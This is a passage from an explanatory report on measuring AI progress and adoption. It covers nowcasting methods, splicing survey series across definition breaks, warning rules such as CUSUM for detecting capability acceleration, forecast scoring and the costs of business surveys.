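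Two numbers, θ₁ and θ₂, now determine all 13 weights, so with the constant and one overall coefficient the model has four parameters instead of 14. The drawback is having to assume that the curve has the right shape and stays the same over time.

MIDAS is awkward when series end on different dates, because each pattern of missing weeks needs its own version of the equation. *Reservoir Computing for Macroeconomic Forecasting with Mixed Frequency Data* (2022) lists this among MIDAS's main practical disadvantages. One way around this is to fit a separate model for each indicator and average the forecasts. *Benchmarking Econometric and Machine Learning Methodologies in Nowcasting* (2022) did this, weighting each model by its past accuracy and giving the worst one no weight.

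Published tests of MIDAS use long records. *Machine Learning Time Series Regressions with an Application to Nowcasting* (2020) tested a version that chose among 118 series, using 62 quarters of American GDP from 2002 to mid-2017. The model's nowcasts were about as accurate as those of professional forecasters.

**Dynamic factor models.** These assume that many series move together because a few unobserved factors drive them all. Each series equals its average, plus its own response to the factors, plus noise that belongs to that series alone. The model estimates the factors with a Kalman filter, a procedure that makes a prediction, waits for data and corrects itself:

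new estimate = prediction + K × (observed value − predicted value)

In the simplest case, K is P/(P + R), where P is the variance of the prediction's error and R is the variance of the noise in the new reading. If the model predicts growth of 2 points with P = 1, and a new reading with R = 3 shows growth of 4 points, K is 0.25 and the estimate moves to 2.5. A noisier series has a larger R, so the same reading would move the estimate less.

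The filter handles ragged edges more naturally than the other methods. When a reading is missing, the filter keeps its prediction, and the uncertainty grows until the next release. But the analyst has to estimate how strongly each series responds to each factor, how the factors change over time and how noisy everything is, which takes many years of data on many series.

### Two nowcasts with long histories

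The Federal Reserve Bank of New York updates its factor model of American GDP growth every Friday. *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* (Almuzara, Baker and colleagues, 2023) describes the current version, which uses 35 monthly and quarterly series with data starting in January 1985. The model combines the two frequencies by treating a quarter's growth as a weighted average of five monthly growth rates, with weights of 1/9, 2/9, 3/9, 2/9 and 1/9.

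Each week the bank shows how far every release moved the estimate. On 20 January 2023, for example, retail sales and industrial production were weaker than the model had predicted, and the nowcast fell. Someone tracking AI progress could usefully adopt this practice without a model by writing down an expected value before each release.

The result is imprecise even with nearly four decades of data. In a reconstruction of 2006 to 2019, the typical error on the day before the first official GDP estimate was about 1.1 percentage points of annualised growth (the square root of a mean squared error of 1.3). From late 2020 to early 2023 it was about 2.8 points. For the first quarter of 2022, the model's estimate of growth was 4.1%, while the first official estimate was −1.4%.

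The bank suspended the original model in September 2021 because the pandemic had made the data too volatile. Almuzara and colleagues added a COVID factor and other safeguards to the new model, then reconstructed its estimates for 2020. Even with these changes, it would have put annualised growth at −143% in early May, after the April employment figures, although an economy cannot shrink by more than 100%. By the end of the quarter, the estimate was close to the official −33%. A model fitted to ordinary years can be badly wrong when conditions move outside their historical range, as they regularly do in AI series.

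The Weekly Economic Index, which Lewis, Mertens and Stock began in March 2020, is simpler. It combines ten daily and weekly series, including retail sales, unemployment claims, electricity output and railway traffic. According to the Dallas Fed's *About the WEI*, the economists convert each series to its change over 52 weeks and put them all on a common scale. They then extract the first principal component, the weighted sum that captures as much of the series' shared movement as possible. Finally, they scale this to GDP growth, so that a reading of −2 sustained for a quarter corresponds on average to GDP 2% lower than a year before.

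Lewis, Mertens and colleagues (2022) report in *Measuring real activity using a weekly economic index* that eight of the ten series in their index are available by the Thursday after the week they describe. The index still depends on the slow series, because scaling it requires a long record of GDP.

### Why most AI series are too short

Several AI series are still short. The Census Bureau asked its old AI question for about two years and has asked the broader one for about a year. The Real-Time Population Survey of workers first asked about generative AI in August 2024 and had six readings by November 2025, which would leave only two degrees of freedom in a MIDAS model with four parameters. The Remote Labor Index began only in October 2025.

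American GDP data since 1985 cover several recessions and recoveries, so analysts can check whether another series falls and rises with GDP. AI series are shorter and have mostly just risen. Any two rising series fit each other well, even if they are unrelated, so a close fit over two years is poor evidence of a useful relationship.

Pooling partly helps when data are scarce. *Nowcasting and aggregation* (2025) estimates MIDAS models for a panel of euro area countries together, so that estimates for countries with little data also draw on data from the rest. A tracker could pool industries in the same way. But data on twenty industries over one year still cover only one year, and a change in the survey question would affect all twenty at once.

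The table gives a rough guide to what the available history allows. It combines the IMF's minimums with the considerations above.

| Annual readings under one definition | What to do |
|---|---|
| None or one | Show the fast series on its own, with the annual figure beside it |
| Two to four | Anchor the past with Denton's method; mark estimates for the current year as provisional |
| Five to nine | Also estimate the current year from the ratio, and check each estimate when the survey arrives |
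| Ten or more | Try Chow and Lin's regression or a mixed-frequency model, and keep it only if it beats Denton's method |

Most AI trackers will be in the first two rows for several years. When two defensible ways of carrying the ratio forward give different estimates, such as the 34.0% and 35.0% above, publishing both estimates is more informative than fitting a bigger model to the same few numbers.

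### Joining series across a break

Anchoring assumes that neither series changes its definition. Suppose that in the invented example, four of the ten points of growth came from a broader survey question, so the second year would have averaged 26% under the old question instead of 30%. Denton's method estimates adoption in the last quarter of the first year at 23.6% using the 30% figure, but 22.6% using the 26% figure. The extra point comes from the broader question, which had not yet been introduced. Changes in definition therefore have to be corrected for before anchoring.

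Splicing joins the two sides of a break in a series by an estimated adjustment. Ratio splicing multiplies the old figures by new/old at the join, and additive splicing adds the difference, new − old. The best evidence for either adjustment comes from an overlap, a period in which the publisher measures both ways. If the old method reads 10, 12 and 14 during the overlap and the new one reads 17, 19 and 21, the difference is a constant 7 while the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.5, so additive splicing fits better.

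An overlap can also show that no simple splice will work. When METR revised its tasks, its estimate of GPT-4's time horizon fell by more than half and its estimate of GPT-5's rose by more than half, so no single scaling factor can convert the old series to the new one.

The Census survey broadened its AI question in November 2025 without running the old and new versions in parallel. The government shutdown left a gap between them, which the U.S. Census Bureau puts at six weeks. At the earlier pace, real adoption would have grown by about 0.6 percentage points between the last old reading and the first new one, so the jump combines real growth with the effect of the broader question.

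Goldschlag gives national rates of 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 and 10% in September 2025 under the old wording, then 17.3% under the new. Ratio splicing multiplies the old figures by 1.73, which raises 4.6% to 8.0%. Additive splicing adds 7.3 points, which raises 4.6% to 11.9%. The estimated growth in adoption over those 20 months is 9.3 points with ratio splicing and 5.4 points with additive splicing, and nobody can check which method's assumption is right.

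Ratio splicing assumes that the old question always missed the same proportion of AI users. Additive splicing assumes that it always missed the same share of all firms, so 7.3% of firms would have been using AI even when none reported it under the old question. That becomes hard to believe further back in time.

The problem is worse for individual industries because the jump varied so much between them. The table applies the national adjustments to the industries with the smallest and largest percentage jumps of the five Allen compared. The old and new rates are calculated from the size of each jump.

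| Industry | Old wording | Old × 1.73 | Old + 7.3 points | New wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional services | 22.6% | 39.0% | 29.9% | 33.2% |
| Manufacturing | 4.7% | 8.2% | 12.0% | 12.2% |

Using the national ratio would create a false drop of almost six points at the join in the chart for professional services, and a false rise of four points in the chart for manufacturing. The national difference works much better here, though its near-perfect match in manufacturing is partly luck, since figures for single industries are noisy.

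Separate factors for each industry would remove the false movements at the join, but they are very imprecise. Even if both manufacturing rates have a standard error of only one point, the true ratio could lie anywhere from about 1.4 to 3.8. Multiplying two years of history by such an uncertain factor would make its growth almost meaningless.

The second Census supplement asks about each business function separately, so it may partly link the old series to the new one. Bonney and colleagues found that 52% of AI-using firms used AI in sales and marketing, while production was far behind and among the least common uses. Counting only the firms that use AI in production would come close to continuing the old series. But firms may have read the old wording more broadly than they read "production" on a list, so this method needs testing before anyone relies on it.

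Until then, it is better to leave the gap visible. Poleg's *Firms using AI* plots the two wordings as separate lines with a break between them. Many questions about growth can be answered without a splice. Poleg's *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed* fits a trend to the old wording alone and finds that it steepened from 1.2 to 4.4 points a year around August 2024. Poleg calls the date exploratory because the same data were used to find the turning point and to measure it.

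If a user insists on one continuous line, the tracker can publish a spliced version beside the original figures. Including the factor used to join the series, the evidence for it and an uncertainty range lets anyone undo the adjustment.

### Storing vintages and publishing revisions

Anchored figures get revised even when the fast series does not. In the invented example, an analyst who had only the first annual survey would have used the ratio 0.435 throughout the second year and published 23.5%, 25.2%, 27.0% and 28.7%. After the second survey, those figures would have become 25.8%, 28.7%, 31.5% and 34.0%. The last figure rises by more than five percentage points, though nobody corrected an error in the indicator.

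The first year changes too, and its final quarter rises from 22.6% to 23.6%. The IMF recommends leaving at least the previous two or three years open to revision whenever new annual data arrive. Earlier years hardly change, so the publisher can leave them fixed if it announces this policy in advance.

A tracker should therefore never overwrite a number. Each stored value needs four labels: the period it describes, the date its publisher released it, the date the tracker copied it, and the version of the definition or method behind it. The current chart shows the latest value for each period, and a query by date returns the values that were available on that date.

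Even careful publishers can show two histories of the same series. The Dallas Fed re-estimates the weights of the Weekly Economic Index every January and July. It puts the recalculated history and earlier vintages in its download files but doesn't revise past values in its interactive chart. Someone who copies old values from the chart and new ones from the file will mix the two histories.

Testing a method fairly also requires vintages. Almuzara and colleagues gave their model only the data available on each past Friday. Today's revised figures would have included corrections that forecasters did not yet have. From 2006 to 2019, the final nowcast had a mean squared error of 1.3 against the first official GDP estimate and 2.1 against the third, so researchers have to state which vintage they measured accuracy against.

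When revised figures come out, the tracker should publish the old value, the new value and the reason for the change. The reason may be new source data, a new annual survey, a changed method or a corrected mistake, and readers should respond differently to each. A running average of the revisions is also useful. In the example, the second year's four estimates rise by 3.9 points on average. If the next year's estimates do the same, the fast series is growing too slowly relative to the survey, and the analyst should adjust the ratio to account for this before the next survey.

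### One index or a table of separate series

People who commission a tracker often want a single number for AI progress. The Weekly Economic Index is a good precedent. The FRED Blog's *The state of the economy, weekly* argues that each fast series gives only part of the picture, but together they may be informative. Averaging also reduces noise. If ten series have independent errors of equal size, the error in their average is about a third as large. A fixed index makes it harder for people to pick whichever series suits their argument.

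A composite index is difficult to weight because the weights depend on a judgement about what matters, and different weights can give very different results. Suppose that over a year capability rises by three units on a standardised scale, adoption rises by one, and economic effects don't change. With equal weights, the index rises by 1.3. With weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, in that order, it rises by 2.1, and with the same weights reversed it rises by 0.6.

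Letting a computer choose the weights does not avoid that judgement. A principal component gives more weight to series that move together, whether or not they are important. If a tracker contains three benchmark series that move in lockstep and one employment series unrelated to them, the first principal component gives employment a weight of zero. Adding a fourth benchmark that moves with the other three would make coverage look better without changing the result.

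The Weekly Economic Index largely avoids this problem because its ten series all respond to the business cycle and GDP is an agreed target. The Epoch Capabilities Index has a similar justification, since most benchmark scores reflect a common ability. AI progress as a whole has no agreed target. In 2026 capability rose very fast while most measures of economic transformation stayed neutral, so an average of the two would have shown moderate progress and described neither accurately.

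A composite therefore makes sense only when its components measure the same quantity. A capability index can combine several benchmarks, and an adoption index could combine several measures of business adoption if they count roughly the same thing. Capability, adoption and economic effects should stay in separate rows of a table, each with its latest value, change, uncertainty and the period it covers.

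A table takes longer to read than a single index, and if it has a dozen rows, some will move by chance every month. A minister with one minute may remember only the most dramatic row. A short written summary above the table can address this better than an index can, because it can describe how two measures rose while a third stood still. If the sponsor still requires one number, the tracker should list that number's components and weights, and show how it changes under at least two other reasonable sets of weights.

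## Telling a real acceleration from noise

A table of separate series needs a warning rule, a condition fixed in advance for when the tracker's owner should respond to a movement. Two figures describe how well the rule works. The detection delay is the time between a real change and the rule firing. The false alarm rate is how often the rule fires when nothing has changed.

Improving one figure usually makes the other worse. Suppose a monthly reading has a 5% chance of crossing a threshold by luck, and a 50% chance once progress has really sped up. A rule that fires on a single crossing notices the change after two months on average, but it also gives a false alarm about every 20 months. A rule that needs two crossings in a row gives a false alarm only about every 35 years, but takes six months on average to notice a real change. (If p is the chance of a crossing, the average wait is 1/p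 months for one crossing and (1 + p)/p² for two in a row.)

Accelerations are especially hard to catch early because their effects build up slowly. If the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) started rising by 28 points a year instead of 14, after a month it would be only 1.2 points higher than on the old trend. That is less than the standard error of a leading model's score, which is about 1.9 points.

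### Testing a rule on artificial data

Ho and colleagues tested a warning rule on simulated data, where they knew whether progress had sped up. A typical simulation had five steps:

1. They generated about 600 imaginary models over ten years. Capability rose in a straight line until a chosen date, such as the start of 2027, and then rose two, four or eight times as fast. Random noise moved the models off the line.
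2. They generated 30 benchmarks whose difficulty rose steadily throughout.
3. They gave each model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and dropped scores too close to 0% or 100% to be informative.
4. They estimated the models' capabilities from the scores alone, with the method behind the ECI.
5. They fitted two joined straight lines to the best models and let the computer choose where the lines met. The rule fired if the second line was steeper than the first by more than a set factor.

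The rule detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months when noise was moderate and every model sped up. Noise had the largest effect on the delay, which became about four times as long when noise rose from half to four times the moderate level. Detection was also 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter of them did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

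The rule was fast partly because it fired easily. In simulations with no acceleration, it fired 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. A line fitted to a few months of scores has a very uncertain slope, and a search over all possible turning points tends to select one where chance makes the bend look sharp.

Ho and colleagues therefore recommend the rule only for flagging possible accelerations to investigate further. Their figure for the delay also leaves out the weeks that real evaluators need to test a model and publish its scores.

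### Adding up small surprises

Ho and colleagues suggest that sequential testing, which is designed for people who look again whenever a new reading arrives, could reduce the false alarms. One of the simplest sequential methods is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It keeps a running total of how far readings exceed a reference value:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − r)

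Here xₜ is the latest gain, and r is halfway between the gain expected at the old pace and the gain expected at the pace worth detecting. The rule raises an alarm when S passes a threshold H. At the old pace, most gains are below r, so S keeps returning to zero. After an acceleration, several moderately high gains can together push S past H, even if none is remarkable alone.

Before spring 2024, the best ECI rose by about 8 points a year, or 2 points a quarter. r should be 3 to detect a doubling to 4 points a quarter. The table shows the rule applied to Epoch AI's data as of 1 September 2026, starting from S = 0.

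| Quarter | Gain in the best ECI | S |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Q2 2024 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Q3 2024 | 6.6 | 4.1 |
| Q4 2024 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| Q1 2025 | 2.0 | 6.1 |
| Q2 2025 | 2.9 | 6.0 |
| Q3 2025 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Q4 2025 | 5.1 | 7.6 |
| Q1 2026 | 3.5 | 8.04 |
| Q2 2026 | 3.9 | 9.0 |

The choice of H decides how cautious the rule is. A standard approximation for the average number of readings before it fires is

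(e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1)/(2Δ²), with b = H/σ + 1.166 and Δ = (average gain − r)/σ.

The standard deviation of the quarterly gains, σ, has been about 1.7 points since mid-2024. If we round σ up to 2, Δ is −0.5 at the old pace and +0.5 at the doubled pace.

| H | Average time between false alarms | Average delay if the pace doubles | When the rule would have fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 10 years | 13 months | End of September 2024 |
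| 6 points | 30 years | 19 months | End of December 2024 |
| 8 points | 85 years | 25 months | End of March 2026 |

These times are approximate because the formula assumes that gains are independent and follow a bell curve, but the gain in a record can never be negative. Nobody could have run this test in 2024, because Ho and colleagues didn't publish the method behind the index until 2025.

CUSUM also doesn't distinguish a single jump from a lasting change of pace. In the first three quarters of 2025, the best ECI rose by 7.3 points, a rate of about 10 points a year, and S drifted downwards. Someone at the time could reasonably have concluded that the burst of progress was over.

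### How much to believe an alarm

The probability that an alarm is real depends on how common accelerations are. Suppose one occurs in 10% of the periods a tracker covers, and the warning rule detects 90% of them. In the simulations, the rule's false alarm rate was 38%. Over 1,000 periods, it would detect 90 of the 100 accelerations and raise 342 false alarms in the other 900 periods. Only 90 of the 432 alarms would be real, so an alarm raises the probability of an acceleration from 10% to about 21%.

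A second measure can help a great deal. Suppose it catches 80% of real accelerations, gives false alarms 10% of the time, and its errors are independent of the first measure's. It will confirm 72 of the 90 real alarms and about 34 of the 342 false ones. The probability that an acceleration is real therefore rises to 68% if the second measure also gives an alarm, and falls to about 6% if it doesn't.

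People who start with different expectations can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same alarm. Someone who put the probability of an acceleration at 50% would raise it to 70% after the first alarm alone.

The 68% also depends heavily on the two measures being independent. If the second measure repeats half of the first one's false alarms, it will confirm 171 of them instead of 34, and the probability of a real acceleration after both alarms falls to 30%.

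Measures based on benchmarks are likely to share errors because they use many of the same models and tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change of pace in four measures, including an index of mathematical ability. That index includes results from FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, three tests that Ho and colleagues also used for their general scale. Unusually good results on those tests would raise both the index and the general scale.

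Developers' training choices also link the measures. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of its four measures, and those three concentrate on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields automatically, so the fields suit reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful attempts. All three measures could speed up together while AI improved no faster at work that is harder to check. Payments, computing prices or human judgements of finished work would be better second measures because they have different weaknesses.

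### Checking twelve indicators at once

The more indicators a tracker has, the more of them will look unusual by chance. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker of economic transformation has 12 indicators, each graded against the 80th and 95th percentiles of simulated values. If nothing had changed, 12 × 0.20 = 2.4 indicators would reach the 80th percentile on average, and 12 × 0.05 = 0.6 would reach the 95th. The chance that at least one reached the 95th would be 46%.

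In July 2026, six indicators were at or above the 80th percentile, including two above the 95th. If the indicators were independent, six or more would reach the 80th percentile about 2% of the time.

But the indicators are not independent. Output growth and productivity growth tend to move together, for example, and two other indicators both depend on investment in software. Correlation leaves the average at 2.4 but makes extreme counts more common. If p is the chance that one of n indicators passes, and ρ is the correlation between any two indicators' results (pass or fail), the variance of the number that pass is

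n × p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0, the standard deviation is 1.4, and six passes are 2.6 standard deviations above the average. With ρ = 0.3, the standard deviation is 2.9, and six passes are only 1.3 standard deviations above it. If all 12 indicators were perfectly correlated, they would all pass together 20% of the time.

Three productivity measures that rise together are closer to one piece of evidence than to three, so a tracker's owner should group related indicators before counting them.

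### The acceleration of 2024

The best-documented acceleration in AI capabilities happened in 2024. Epoch AI analysed 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which set a new ECI record. It fitted two joined lines to the records, as Ho and colleagues had done, and repeated the analysis on resampled data to estimate the uncertainty.

| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
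| Pace before the bend, in ECI points a year | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Pace after the bend, in ECI points a year | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Speed-up | 1.9 times | 1.3 to 3.1 times |
| Date of the bend | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

Two lines always fit the data at least as well as one, so Epoch AI penalised the extra parameters. The two-line model still scored better in about 80% of the resampled datasets under the stricter of two standard penalties, and in 90% under the other. METR's time horizons show a similar but smaller speed-up of 40%, in October 2024.

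Ho and colleagues also applied their rule to real data. It placed the bend in April 2024 and estimated a speed-up of 1.95 times, just under their threshold of two. The rule would therefore have narrowly missed this acceleration, even though it often detected one in simulations that had none.

The most likely cause of the acceleration is the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI compared eight types of curve by how well each predicted data that had not been used to fit it. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, gave the best predictions for the ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others.

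An April bend seems too early for this explanation, because the first reasoning models appeared in September. The jump between the two trends may account for the difference. A fit made of joined lines cannot include a jump, so it starts the steeper line earlier to reach the higher scores. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the trend for reasoning models starts 4.7 points above the older trend. The two lines cross in early February 2024 when extended backwards, but this doesn't imply that anything special happened then.

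"Reasoning" also covers several changes that came within a few months of each other. Developers used more reinforcement learning and devoted more computing power to each answer, and models began to write out their reasoning. Nobody has separated the effects of these changes. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. That test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on such conditions. But the analysis had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, so it could have missed an acceleration.

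Establishing any of this took a long time. METR's first paper on time horizons, published in March 2025, raised the possibility that progress had sped up in 2024. Epoch AI estimated that the bend came in April 2024, using data up to December 2025, 20 months later. The comparison of explanations followed in April 2026.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) recalls that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the new, faster trend would last. Todd often forecast progress halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress then followed the new one.

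### Signs of a further acceleration in 2026

Public ECI scores showed no further acceleration up to mid-August 2026. On 13 August the record was still Claude Fable 5's 162.5 from June, 2 points below the trend line, which rises 14 points a year and had reached 164.5.

A CUSUM rule also shows no acceleration. A rule designed to detect a doubling from 3.5 to 7 points a quarter would set r at 5.25, and no quarterly gain from the start of 2025 to June 2026 was that large. Even with a rule designed to detect a 40% speed-up, the running sum would have reached only 0.9 points before falling back to zero. These data end before the release of GPT-6 Astra and the other leading models of the autumn.

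In spring 2026, Todd examined the jump to Claude Mythos Preview in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, the model represented about six months of progress in two months, but outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch AI's index.

A reader of the essay pointed out that both figures used the same Anthropic scores. Both can be right because Anthropic's models had been behind the leaders on the index. Mythos Preview was a large step up from Anthropic's earlier models, but it may only have caught up with the best models from all developers.

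Todd also checked whether AI could have caused the jump by making Anthropic's researchers more productive. An outside estimate suggested that AI made them about 1.6 times as productive. Research also needs computing power, so this would speed up overall progress only about 1.2 times, too little to explain the jump. Todd found it more plausible that the jump was a fluke or came from catching up or an unusually large training run, but concluded that it was too early to tell.

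In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the results for public models alone could reflect a one-time jump at Mythos Preview, with no lasting change of pace. But including Anthropic's newest unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times, which is hard to explain by a one-time jump.

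This makes a real acceleration at Anthropic more likely than not, but it is weaker evidence of an acceleration across AI as a whole. The published estimate relies mainly on benchmark scores, so it is not independent of the other capability measures. The new tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November cannot settle the question because they created a series break. A reasonable entry for December 2026 would be "probable at Anthropic, unconfirmed across the public frontier".

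Some forecasters reacted much more strongly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Before METR's assessment, the most bullish of them gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Afterwards, they all thought it likely in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Mowshowitz already expected fast progress and changed his view little. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which the same evidence moves people by different amounts depending on their prior beliefs.

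### Writing forecasts down first

People can find an explanation for almost any reading after it arrives. A forecast recorded beforehand makes that harder. Each forecast should include the exact measure and version, the date, a central estimate, a range with a stated probability, and what the forecaster would conclude from a reading outside that range.

Epoch AI's trend already provides such a forecast. A model that sets a new record on 31 December 2026 should have an ECI of about 169.9, with a 90% chance of falling between 166.2 and 176.3. If the pace had doubled in early June, the expected score would be about 178. A score of 180 would be good evidence of an acceleration, while one of 171 would suggest that the old pace had continued.

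Todd's October 2026 review shows how to score such forecasts. Todd had made several of them for a forecasting panel, starting in August 2025.

| Measure | Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 | What had happened by the review |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 6 hours | Seemed on track |
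| Yearly revenue rate of leading AI companies | $225 billion | Looked too high, but within the stated range |

The FrontierMath score had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, a year before the forecast date. Todd counted three forecasts within their ranges and two misses, both of which predicted much slower progress than occurred. If the ranges were meant to hold 80% of the time, two or more misses in five would happen by chance about a quarter of the time. The size and shared direction of the misses are better evidence than their number that Todd had the pace wrong.

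One simple way to score a range is to add its width to a penalty for missing. For an 80% range, the standard penalty is ten times the distance by which the result falls outside, and lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster had given FrontierMath a range of 20–50%. A result of 94% would score 30 + 10 × 44 = 470. A range of 20–95% would have scored 75. The width counts because a range that wide is of little use for planning. Scoring a plain continuation of the trend the same way shows whether the forecaster's judgement improves on it.

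Todd also found a mistake in his own handling of low benchmark scores. A rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%. It is safer to forecast capability on a scale like the ECI and then convert the result into a benchmark score.

Forecasters sometimes predict AI progress accurately and sometimes underestimate it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared the median forecasts in a survey with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, close to the best score of 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was about 20 points too low. When forecasts for different measures all miss in the same direction, the tracker's owner should treat that pattern itself as a signal.

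Some readings are too noisy to show whether a forecast was right. In January 2026 Cotra gave a range of 15 to 40 hours for the best METR time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of a result on either side. By March the 95% interval around METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 covered that whole range. The tracker should mark such a reading as "unresolved" instead of a hit or a miss.

### From an alarm to a decision

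An alarm should start a fixed procedure, so that people don't decide how seriously to take it according to whether they like the result.

1. **A monthly signal prompts a check.** The analyst finds out whether the test setup, survey question, mix of customers or version of the data has changed. They also check whether the alarm depends on a single model, and compare the reading with the recorded forecast. If a change of method explains the alarm, it ends here.
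2. **The analyst writes down what would confirm it.** Todd's spring essay is a good model. It listed five questions for the following three months, including whether the next one or two major models would also be above trend on the ECI and whether computing prices would keep rising. The models that set ECI records in April and June were 1.6 and 0.5 points above the trend, well within the normal range, so they did not confirm an acceleration.
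3. **A quarterly change series confirms the direction.** At least one confirming series should have different weaknesses from the signal that raised the alarm. If the series agree, the owner changes the pace assumed in plans. If they don't, the owner closes the alarm or sets a date to look again.
4. **The annual baseline settles the level.** The analyst corrects the faster series to match it, then counts the year's false alarms and measures the delay before any real ones. If the rule fired too often or too late, this is the time to change its threshold.

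The whole procedure can take more than a year, and some decisions must be made sooner. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L if the acceleration is real. It is worth taking when the probability of an acceleration is greater than C/L. If extra safety testing costs a tenth as much as the loss it would prevent, the threshold is 10%, so the 21% probability after a first alarm would justify it. A long delay to a product might cost half as much as the loss, so it would need a probability above 50%, which in the earlier example requires the second, independent measure.

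The people responsible should agree on these costs and actions before an alarm. Where possible, they should choose reversible precautions that each expire on a set date unless the quarterly series confirm the acceleration or someone makes a new case for keeping them.

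## A sample tracker, its costs and its upkeep

The table shows one complete tracker for the United States, with three monthly signals, four quarterly change series and four annual baselines. The latencies are approximate. Most entries in the fifth column are checks on direction rather than anchors. If the ECI ended, the Progress Index in Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* could replace it, because it also uses item response theory to estimate general capability.

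| Question | Source | Layer | Latency | Slower check or anchor | Main weakness | Replacement if it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a model made a sudden jump? | ARC-AGI-3, then ARC-AGI-4; standard setup | Monthly | Days to weeks after a model's release | ECI | Can saturate in months | Another new benchmark with private questions |
| How fast is general capability rising? | ECI | Quarterly | Weeks after a release | METR's time horizon | Each refit changes past values | Progress Index |
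| How long a task can models complete? | METR, new series from November 2026 | Annual | One to two weeks or more | None | Wide intervals | A team's own timed tasks |
| What share of paid projects can AI complete? | Remote Labor Index | Annual | Varies by model | None | May saturate in 2027 | A harder set of freelance projects |
| How much AI research does AI do? | Developers' figures and METR's reviews | Annual | Irregular | None | Confidential evidence | Capital share of research spending |
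| Are more firms paying for AI? | Ramp AI Index | Monthly | About 11 days | BTOS | One company's customers | Another payments company |
| What share of firms use AI? | BTOS, 12-week average | Quarterly | Four days after collection | Annual Business Survey | Voluntary; wording has changed twice | Survey of Business Uncertainty |
| What share of workers use AI? | Gallup | Quarterly | One to two months | None | Relies on workers' own reports | Real-Time Population Survey |
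| Are young workers losing ground in exposed jobs? | Canaries Dashboard | Monthly | Several weeks | American Community Survey | Too many large firms | Current Population Survey |
| Is output per hour growing faster? | Official labour productivity | Quarterly | About five weeks | Yearly revision of the national accounts | Small effects take years to show | Own calculation from GDP and hours |
| Is the whole economy changing? | Transformation Tracker | Annual | Up to 21 months for some inputs | None | Grades mix new and old data | Own calculation from official data |

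A recent reading shows how to use the columns together. In November 2026, the public dashboard Globaia lists Claude Fable 5.2 with an ECI of 174, about six points above the trend line and close to the upper edge of the trend's normal range. The analyst should first look up Claude Fable 5 again to see whether a refit explains the high score. If that model now scores well above its September score of 162.5, part of the jump comes from the refit. If it doesn't, the analyst should check METR's new series and wait for the next one or two major models before changing the assumed pace.

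### What a survey costs

BTOS costs the US government about $2.23 million a year, according to the Census Bureau. Businesses also spend up to 132,500 hours a year answering it, including one ten-minute supplement. The Bureau values that time at $5.5 million, based on average pay of $41.70 an hour for accountants and auditors. It planned for 26,500 replies in each of 24 two-week periods, or 636,000 a year. At that volume, each reply would cost the government $3.51 and the respondent $8.69 in time, about $12 in total.

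The estimated value of respondents' time is probably too high. It assumes ten minutes per form, which is how long respondents think it takes, but the Bureau's software recorded an average of 5.8 minutes. At 5.8 minutes, the time would be worth about $3.2 million.

The government saves very little when fewer firms reply, because it still has to draw the sample, send the invitations and run the website. The next table therefore assumes that its costs don't change. The last column uses the formula for the minimum detectable change between two single releases, with adoption at 25% and a design effect of 1.

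| Replies per fortnight | Government cost per reply | Total cost per reply | Minimum detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,500 (planned) | $3.51 | $12.19 | 0.74 points |
| 20,000 (about the recent number) | $4.65 | $13.33 | 0.85 points |
| 15,000 | $6.19 | $14.88 | 0.98 points |
| 10,000 | $9.29 | $17.98 | 1.20 points |

A tracker should record the number of replies, because the response rate can change even when that number doesn't. The Bureau planned to contact about 213,000 firms a fortnight in the first 12-week cycle of each year and about 88,000 in later cycles. If 26,500 firms replied each fortnight, the response rate would rise from 12% in the first cycle to 30% in later ones.

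The Annual Business Survey takes far more of each firm's time. The Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* puts the total at 295,858 hours for 230,000 firms, or an hour and 17 minutes each. At the same hourly wage, that is $12.3 million, or about $54 per firm. Most of that time goes to questions about research, innovation and the business itself, so the full amount should not be counted as the cost of tracking AI. The survey is a valuable check on BTOS, but it would be a very expensive way to notice a change quickly.

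### What it costs to test models

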